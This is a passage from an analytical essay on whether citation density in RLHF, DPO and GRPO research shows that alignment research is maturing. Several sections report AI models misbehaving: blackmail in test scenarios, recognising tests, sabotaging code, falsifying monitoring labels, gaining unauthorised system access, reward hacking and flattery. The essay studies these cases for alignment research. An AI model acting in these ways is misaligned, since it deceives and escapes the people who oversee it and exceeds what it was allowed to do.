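| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning spelled out | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
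| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data is the striking case, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it matched the best result with less than 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit, where training on near-copies of the test barely helped. The quality of the answers was crucial, since misbehavior went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

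Teaching the model about its constitution through documents and fictional stories also worked, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that developers can align a model beyond the situations they train on, but much of that evidence concerns supervised examples and documents. The evidence is less favorable to preference training. When the team chose examples using the reward model from RLHF, the results were even worse than with a prompted judge, apparently because the reward model could not identify good behavior in these scenarios. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had similar effects.

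In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. These experiments suggest a related limit of preference training. Preference pairs don't include the judge's reasons, so a model may fill them in from documents it was trained on earlier.

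Low scores on such tests also need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on imitations of the blackmail scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. Yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those imitations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recalled that Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests and had recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score is not evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

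Evidence from 2026 shows that preference training leaves serious faults in models. In July, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, or coached whistleblowers. That summer, Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this access to lax operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This evidence doesn't show that models are getting worse, because the Claude models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and case studies don't give rates.

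In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team on December 3 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with the success of the advice data seven months earlier, but both can be true because some training transfers widely and some doesn't. Developers find out which by trying. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Unlike correlations across models, such measurements concern the effects of training, and they could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

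### Work that people cannot check

Premise 3 is largely true for chat assistants whose answers people can judge. Preference training makes these models do what users ask and refuse dangerous requests more often than ability alone would, although it also rewards flattery unless developers test for it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. These opinions are compatible because preference training needs a judge who can tell the better answer from the worse one, and no such judge exists for some of the work that people hope to give to advanced AI.

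*Returning to ARC*, an essay on approaches to alignment, makes a similar point about monitoring and training that avoids rewarding takeover attempts. Even optimists usually expect these techniques to fail once people can't recognise malicious behavior even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the techniques may well all fail at about the same time. Reading a model's written reasoning helps for now, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

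The progress Chen and colleagues found doesn't extend this far either, because their agents could improve only what a benchmark already measured. The researchers warn that harder faults may appear only in work that lasts for days. Even the benchmarks for supervising superhuman AI are doubtful. Researchers often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these correlate with ability at 77.7% and 88.8%, so a model can improve on both just by knowing more and reading better.

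Wen and Zhong's team used QuALITY differently, in a way that may be more useful than the usual score. They knew the right answers and the evaluators didn't, so they could count how often a wrong answer convinced an evaluator. A training method that lowered that number without making the model more accurate would be progress on the problem of supervision, and greater ability alone would not obviously produce that result.

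## How commercial usefulness steers the research

Preference training has a mixed record as alignment research, so demand for better products may have been enough to produce its citations anyway. This rival explanation has five causal steps.

1. Companies adopt methods that improve their products.
2. Adoption pays for data, computing power and open software.
3. With these available, follow-up papers are cheap.
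4. Shared benchmarks let researchers score a new method within days.
5. Each new paper cites its predecessors and rivals.

If this account is right, a dense cluster of papers should form around any method with these advantages, even one that has little to do with human preferences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many developers use to train reasoning models, is a good test because it descends from RLHF but often uses no human judgements.

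### From a product to a reference list

Adoption is the easiest step to confirm. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default in January 2022. That November it released ChatGPT, trained on conversations with nearly the same method. Companies that adopted the method also paid for data. In 2023, Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

Commercial demand can't explain how the work began, though. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He recalls that before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. His team was working on RLHF before it mattered much commercially. The commercial explanation therefore applies only to why the literature grew so large, and a different motive may have started the work.

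Much of the software and data that adoption funds is now free to other researchers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model for programmers. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on NeMo-RL, an open library from the chipmaker Nvidia that already implemented GRPO. Most of their roughly 260,000 training prompts came from public datasets, including several from Nvidia and one from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. Software for direct preference methods is just as easy to get. LLaMA-Factory, the open library that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used for supervised fine-tuning, also implements DPO, KTO and ORPO.

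The largest subsidy is probably the pretrained model. *G3PO* (2026), *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) study different problems, but all start from Qwen models. The Chinese company Alibaba gives these models away, so none of the teams had to pay for pretraining.

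The remaining work takes less compute and labelling than early RLHF did. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for one reinforcement learning run, on top of thousands of hours of labelling. The rubric experiments used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and eight A100 processors, which a university group can rent. The work on selective evidence trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three or four RTX 3090s, graphics cards made for gaming. The study of tool-using agents needed only 1,000 synthetic examples for its default reinforcement learning run. Direct methods can take even less compute. In Li's comparison, a DPO run on a small model took 20 minutes.

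Scoring is also fast because GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 don't need human graders, whereas InstructGPT's evaluation depended on paid labellers. With short training runs as well, researchers can test a new loss within days. The running times show only that researchers could work this quickly, and writing and review still take much longer.

The reference lists fit the account. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026), which changes how training uses a policy's distance from its reference model, cites PPO, DPO, GRPO, and guided, tree-structured and multi-layer versions of GRPO. A count of citation links would not distinguish between these.

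The papers' origins fit the account fairly well. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote the five main RLHF papers, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO. These projects mostly needed large models or a lot of labelling. DPO, which needed neither, came from Stanford University. But it's hard to infer from an affiliation why someone wrote a paper. A doctoral student who modifies GRPO may want a publication and not care about any product. A method that is easy to modify and score can also attract many variants without commercial demand, as GANs did. Commercial demand may therefore matter more as the source of free models and tools than as a motive.

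### How GRPO works

PPO's value function, which estimates the expected reward, is normally another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without it. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group replaces the value function's estimate. If there are $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

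$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

If a model answers a mathematics problem four times and an automatic check scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean score is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score leaves 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the two wrong answers less likely, using PPO's clipping to limit each step.

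If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the formula becomes

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A correct answer therefore counts for more when it is rare. Its advantage is 1.73 when one answer in four is correct, and 3.87 when one in 16 is. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

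*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* estimates that removing the value function, as GRPO does, roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to this efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and released for anyone to download. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the "de facto algorithm" for training with verifiable rewards.

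Many variants followed, and some differ very little. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, because their standard deviation is zero, and makes a few other changes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) is named for how closely the three methods are related, and it cites a paper called "It takes two: Your GRPO is secretly DPO". Researchers have unified the variants of DPO in the same way. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why*, has one chapter on a "toolbox" of GRPO variants, another on their taxonomy, and a beginner's exercise called "the GRPO Hello-World".

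As the commercial account predicts, a cluster of similar formulas grew up around a reward that can be as simple as whether a sum is right, with no human preferences to explain the cluster. Reference lists and chapter titles make it hard to argue that such a cluster can form only if alignment progresses, though they don't measure citation density. So $P(D \mid C)$, the probability of dense citations when demand drives the work and alignment stays the same, can't be very low.

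### How the human judge dropped out

GRPO began close to preference training. *DeepSeekMath* presents it as a simplification of the PPO stage that Ouyang and colleagues had used, and argues that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which usually learn by comparing answers to the same question. The rewards still came from a trained reward model, but DeepSeek followed Math-Shepherd, a method that labels solution steps automatically. After training on about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder test of competition problems.

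DeepSeek next stopped using neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this over-optimisation in 2022. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with two simple rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known solution or by running tests. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

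*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the steps from GRPO to R1, also records two approaches that DeepSeek tried early on and abandoned. One used a reward model to score each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and the policy would exploit the scores. The other used a value model to guide a search through possible solutions, but the value model was too hard to train. DeepSeek, a company with a product to build, published these failures, and later researchers could use them.

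| Part of the training | InstructGPT (2022) | DeepSeekMath (2024) | R1-Zero (2025) | Mellum 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trained reward model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Value function | Yes | No | No | No |
| KL penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO's clipping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clipping, which came from general reinforcement learning, survived everywhere. Where a program could check the answer, developers dropped the human comparisons and the reward model trained on them, which had linked the method to human intentions. Mellum 2's developers say every prompt in their data had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model whose noise might dominate the training. They also removed the KL penalty, and report that other large open projects have done the same.

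Part of this line of research was therefore about capability. A researcher who improves GRPO's clipping may cite Ouyang and colleagues, but the improvement works just as well for training a model to solve equations as for training one to respect its users' wishes. Citations don't show which of these the work was for, and labels can hide it too. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, calls GRPO "an RLHF method" and lists it next to DPO. Anyone who used that label to collect papers on human feedback would include many that involve no human feedback.

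However, preference rewards disappeared only from tasks with checkable answers. R1-Zero wrote poorly, mixed English with Chinese, and had limited ability outside reasoning, so DeepSeek gave the released R1 several more stages of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek brought preference rewards back in the last stage, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

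DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, generated those preferences by comparing pairs of answers in the format of Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark for chatbots. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, chosen so that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. A benchmark format designed to test finished models thus helped determine what the new model learned. A second reward model was trained for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

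In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train specialist models for different domains, then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them. For tasks without an automatic check, the policy itself now judges answers against rubrics, replacing reward models that output a single number. Training improves both its judging and its answers. People still supply some labels, which DeepSeek describes as a minimal set. Other projects mix automatic checks with model judgments. *G3PO*, tested on medical questions, combines a check for correctness with a model's scores for reasoning steps. Even Mellum 2's checking software includes a judge model for free-form answers, which fits awkwardly with the claim that every prompt has an unambiguous check.

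Some knowledge also passed from one branch to the other. Researchers had found that DPO can make preferred answers less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies a form of the same effect in GRPO and cites the work on DPO. A diagnosis made for preference pairs was therefore useful where the reward had nothing to do with preferences. This is cumulative research, though the knowledge it added was about how to optimise language models.

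Verifiable rewards can also help with alignment. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, but flattery doesn't affect a program that compares numbers. Weak tests can still reward bad code, though, and no such check exists for whether advice was honest.

### Christiano and his critics

The GRPO papers show how the methods developed after ChatGPT. Whether the original work on RLHF did more good than harm is a separate question, on which people who take the risks of AI seriously have disagreed. Christiano's main defence is that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. It is difficult to persuade anyone to study how RLHF might fail until someone has built it and seen it fail. Several more ambitious proposals also need the same technical parts. One is debate, in which AI systems argue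 in front of a human judge, and another is recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone.

He asks readers to reject "a vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and says each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. So one of RLHF's main inventors rejects premise 3 of the argument from citations as a general rule, though he still believes his own early papers satisfied it.

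Christiano also answers several objections, the first being that RLHF brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI more useful and profitable. He replies that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' revenue at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that someone would build it.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic whom Christiano calls Oliver found its argument baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In Oliver's view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, but the two were defining investment differently. Oliver was counting all spending on AI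 in 2023, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% in that total.

Christiano and Oliver still disagreed more about the effect of the money. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Oliver put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks because he thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as other spending on AI, with more of it going directly into building general AI. He also worried that the number of companies now competing would make caution and regulation harder. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF alone would account for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Both men called their numbers guesses, and the thread contained no data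 that could settle the disagreement.

If Oliver is right, RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, which strongly supports the first step of the causal account. Christiano, defending the safety work, argues that imitation would have done nearly as well. If he is right, commercial need was a weaker reason to adopt RLHF in 2022 than it seems in hindsight, which weakens the claim that sales explain the work.

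### What each counterfactual needs

Oliver's position holds only if ChatGPT would have been much less successful with the next best method. The closest thing to a test is a comparison between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. He and another commenter credited ChatGPT's success largely to its convenient, free chat interface. A third commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

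The comparison is imperfect because the two models may also have had different pretraining data. The supervised model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning adds to human feedback. Without any work on learning from human judgements, perhaps neither model would have existed.

Oliver later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in February 2023. He called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so erratically, and an outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another participant suggested that the two methods differ little in the quality of their best answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones. That would explain why ordinary benchmarks showed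 a small gap while a company worried about its reputation might see a large one.

The critics' case also depends on others taking a long time to develop the method. Oliver observed that, apart from Anthropic, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. But Schulman was also motivated by safety, so Oliver didn't accept him as an independent case.

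Two projects outside that circle, the summariser by Florian Böhm and colleagues and Google's LaMDA, are better evidence because both learned from human ratings. They suggest that the idea would probably have been discovered before long, but neither shows that another company would have turned it into a product by the end of 2022. DeepSeek's later success isn't useful evidence here, because *DeepSeekMath* started from the PPO stage of RLHF.

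Defenders of the work have a different difficulty. If companies would soon have built RLHF anyway, the early research did little harm, but it also did little good. Let $t$ be the number of months by which the safety researchers brought RLHF forward, $b$ the benefit to safety of having it a month earlier, and $h$ the harm from faster commercial progress. The net effect is then

$$t \times (b - h).$$

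If someone else would have done it, $t$ is smaller, but the effect is still positive only if $b$ is larger than $h$.

Christiano argues that $b$ is large because an early start lets researchers move on to the next problem and steers developers towards a cleaner method than the improvised fixes they would otherwise use. He argues that $h$ is small, partly because holding back a useful technique only delays progress, which then arrives more suddenly. But the argument against the work's impact that he found most compelling lowers $b$. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF didn't function well with models of GPT-3's ability, so the researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that worked at a smaller scale. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and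 was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

The evidence therefore suggests that $t$ was fairly short, but is little help in determining whether the effect was positive or negative. That depends on how useful the extra time with RLHF was to alignment researchers, which neither ChatGPT's popularity nor the number of papers can show.

### When commercial pull helps safety

Even if companies adopted preference training to sell assistants, it gave their customers models that refuse more dangerous requests. A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and they are much more likely to use one that also improves the product. That is why Ouyang and colleagues worried about the alignment tax. Christiano adds that alignment researchers who refused to work on anything useful to companies would have little of the engineering experience that later methods will need.

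A company that relies on a method also has a reason to find out where it fails. DeepSeek gave up neural reward models for reasoning because policies exploited them, which is a problem for both alignment researchers and product developers. Mellum 2's developers tried to reproduce the benefit of a published data mixture for long documents and found that the mixture lowered their scores by two to three points. That result did not concern preferences, but a mature field needs such attempts at replication, and the developers made this one because they wanted a better model.

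One objection is that RLHF lets companies remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing the cause. Christiano accepts that some bad behavior will look fine, but thinks companies would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder fixes. He also points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak judge, when they want to study what RLHF might conceal.

Commercial pressure mainly corrects faults that users notice. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o because users could see what was wrong. Developers also concentrate on what they can score. Mellum 2's reinforcement learning covered code, mathematics, tool use, following instructions, reasoning and general knowledge, while examples of safe answers and refusals appeared only in the earlier supervised stage. That may be a sensible choice for a programming assistant, but it leaves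 safety outside the part of training that has attracted so many new papers. Customers are also unlikely to demand fixes for errors they can't detect. Christiano includes training models to answer correctly when human overseers can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available in his list of the work he would most like to see.

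## What citation density says about the maturity of alignment research

The argument from citations assumes that papers on preference training cite one another densely, but no published study appears to have measured this. Researchers have counted safety papers, averaged their citations and mapped co-authorship, and these results give some idea of how useful a measure of citation density would be.

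### Counting the papers

In 2026, a language model sorted 55,794 papers, all those accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

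The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 areas. Six of them show how uneven the field is.

| Area | Papers | Possible citation links within the area |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | 215,496 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 104,196 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that is hard to check) | 164 | 13,366 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 561 |
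| Control (limiting the harm a hostile model could do) | 9 | 36 |
| Model organisms (models given a fault so that people can study it) | 5 | 10 |

In an area as small as control, one extra reference changes the density by almost 0.03. The conferences also miss much of the work in these areas, which often appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts.

The model had only titles and abstracts, so whether a paper on preference training counted as safety depended on how its authors described it. A seven-point rubric then scored how centrally each safety paper addressed safety. Neither step checked whether the method made models safer. Some papers are hard to sort. For example, *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) credits training on human preferences with "enhancing their capabilities" in its abstract, then turns to the conflict between safety and helpfulness.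 A paper that presented a similar loss only as a way to win more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 would probably have been classified as general capabilities, even with a nearly identical reference list.

The 457 papers on alignment training therefore do not represent the whole preference training literature, or only that literature. Some may use other kinds of training, and many papers on DPO variants may be in another class. The boundary of "alignment research" divides the cluster, so the citation density on the alignment side depends on where someone draws it.

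A search of the full texts found links to known safety organisations, programmes or funders in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) from 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change these results much. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the established safety community.

That could be a sign of maturity, since a successful field spreads beyond its founders. It could also mean the topic has become fashionable or profitable. The 16% doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the list of safety organisations includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell AI products.

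### Citation averages

The average article on AI safety had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The figures cover about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023.

ETO used a deliberately broad definition, counting research on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on explainability, bias and resistance to noisy data as well as alignment with human values. Articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to count. ETO's classifier might therefore include the InstructGPT paper but leave out many of the DPO variants that followed it.

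Other reviews also find that the field looks different when it is defined broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, such as a system that resists correction. Citation density calculated for this literature would mostly describe work that few people mean when they ask whether alignment research is maturing.

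Even with a perfect definition, an average of 28 would not reveal the density, because the citations can come from anywhere. If every one came from another of the 45,000 safety articles, the density would be

$$\frac{2 \times 28}{44{,}999} \approx 0.0012.$$

The true figure could be far below this upper limit. The number of potential citing papers has also grown quickly. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that work on large language models grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024, and that researchers published over 130,000 English-language articles on the subject in that period. A safety paper about language models could collect more citations each year just because more people were writing about them.

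A few famous papers can also raise an average. In ETO's newer data, safety articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 were among the most-cited tenth of safety articles and averaged 235.3 citations. They made up 14% of the American articles but received about 68% of the citations. This resembles a field where papers all cite the original method but not one another, so density can be low even though the average is high.

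### Networks of authors and papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences. They describe the literature as "densely insular", based on a network of co-authors rather than citations. They chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, whereas citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence.

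In one study of collaboration between safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category. This figure, called homophily, is a share of existing links, not possible ones, so it can be the same in a sparse network as in a dense one. It shows that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, but not whether either group builds on its own results.

Their method is more useful here than their headline figure. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to 90.7%. They also shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random to get a baseline. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, compared with 52.9% after shuffling. Most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, and anyone interpreting a network of papers should allow for the same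 effect.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, comes closest to the missing measurement with a citation network built from 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Only 12,831 of them (36%) were cited by another paper in the set. The share is low partly because Huang could match only 77% of the submissions to a citation database, and many of the rest were rejected papers that nobody had posted elsewhere. Papers from 2024 and 2025 have also had little time to collect citations.

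Huang names RLHF as one of a handful of contributions that reshaped the field, and sorts the papers into 113 topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The main results concern how papers redirect research and whether reviewers notice, not the citation density of particular topics. But most of the data needed to calculate that density for preference training exist, so it would be fairly easy to measure, at least for one conference.

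### Looking for independent checks

One sign of a mature field is that outsiders test its claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the paper's central claim. None of the ten cited one.

With so few papers, the true rate could be well above zero. When a sample of $n$ papers contains no cases, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

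$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

With no cases found in ten papers, the upper limit on how common the practice is comes to 27.8%, which Navaie takes as enough to show that it isn't common. For the four RLHF papers alone, the limit is 49%. A larger study of at least 30 papers is under way, with two people coding each paper instead of one. If it also finds no cases, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

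The more serious problem is that other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper can't cite the replication. Anthropic's first RLHF paper partly replicated OpenAI's central finding, but someone who read only the InstructGPT paper wouldn't know that. Navaie's result is good evidence that alignment researchers rarely arrange outside checks before they publish, but much weaker evidence that nobody checks the results afterwards.

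The ten papers did better on other measures. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

### One cluster can change the total

Suppose someone did measure density across alignment research and found it high. The total could still come mostly from one busy area. Imagine ten papers on preference training with 30 of their 45 possible links, ten papers on other alignment problems with 5 of 45, and two links between the groups. The 20 papers have 190 possible links, so the overall density is

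$$\frac{30 + 5 + 2}{190} \approx 0.19.$$

Without the preference-training papers, the citation density is 5/45, or 0.11. The density for the full set does not show how few links the other papers had.

Smaller literatures tend to look denser, so a fair test compares this result with removing ten of the 20 papers at random. Random removal would leave the density at 0.19 on average, because every pair of papers would have the same chance of surviving. The fall to 0.11 therefore comes from which ten papers were removed.

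Researchers should define the cluster by content, such as the training method each paper uses. If they define it as the papers that cite one another most, removing it will nearly always lower the density, whatever the field is like.

The effect may be smaller in the real literature than in the example. Alignment training makes up about a fifth of the 2,328 safety papers, but pairs of papers within it account for only 4% of the possible links, compared with 24% for the first group in the example. With invented densities of 0.10 for alignment training and 0.01 for everything else, the overall figure would be about 0.013, only a third higher than if alignment training were no denser than the rest. The distortion depends on a cluster's size as well as its density, so it would grow if the count included the preference papers now classed as general capabilities.

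### How far density should change a belief

A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment research is maturing, and then learns that its citations are dense, should revise that figure by Bayes' rule. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the field is maturing and $D$ the observation of dense citations. Then

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D \mid M)\,P(M) + P(D \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}.$$

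Suppose a maturing field would have citations this dense 80% of the time. If an immature field would have them only 10% of the time, the result is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 77\%.$$

But commercial demand might produce dense citations in an immature field as well. If it did so 60% of the time, the same observation would give

$$\frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.66} \approx 36\%.$$

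All these numbers are invented to show which one matters most. Both calculations use the same citations and the same opinion about mature fields. They differ only in how often an immature field would have citations like these. Researchers would have to study other fields to find that out, because they can't learn it by counting alignment papers.

| Chance of dense citations in an immature field | Belief in maturity if citations are dense | Belief if they are not |
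|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 35% | 49% | 12% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |

The middle row suits someone who thinks the commercial explanation has an even chance of being right. The last row probably fits preference training best, since a similar cluster grew up around GRPO, often with no human preferences involved. In that row, sparse citations would be more informative than dense ones, because they would lower the 30% by 12 points, while dense citations would raise it by six.

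### Commercial fields can be mature

Commerce and maturity may be compatible, since many mature fields have customers. In commercial aviation, for example, Navaie notes that designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Web search is more closely related to preference training. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers and found that, of five AI subfields, research on the web and information retrieval had the strongest ties to industry, along with a stable pattern of collaboration.

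The objection is correct, but the inference still fails. The calculation assumes only that demand can make citations dense whether or not the field has matured, not that a commercial field is immature. If demand can do this, density alone can't show whether the field has matured. Demand might also make dense citations more likely in a mature field, but raising that probability from 80% to 95% would raise the final belief that the field is mature from 36% to only 40%.

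People trust airliners because investigators examine crashes, regulators require tests, and the number of accidents is public. This evidence would be convincing even if aeronautical engineers never cited one another. A commercially driven alignment field could earn the same kind of trust with similar evidence, but that evidence is harder to collect because a persuasive wrong answer is much easier to miss than a crash.

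### A mature technique and an unanswered problem

Preference training has much of what a mature technique needs. Developers share a few standard methods and know several ways they fail. Policies exploit their reward models, DPO can make preferred answers less likely, and human judges reward flattery. Researchers have found some of these faults in more than one method, and newcomers can rely on the findings without repeating the work. The tests are less mature, since several popular ones give higher scores to longer answers or to models with more general ability.

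A field can have a mature technique without a good answer to its main problem. Sailors could reliably find their latitude for centuries before they could dependably find their longitude at sea. A large literature on measuring latitude would have contained real knowledge, but it would have been poor evidence that ships could determine their position.

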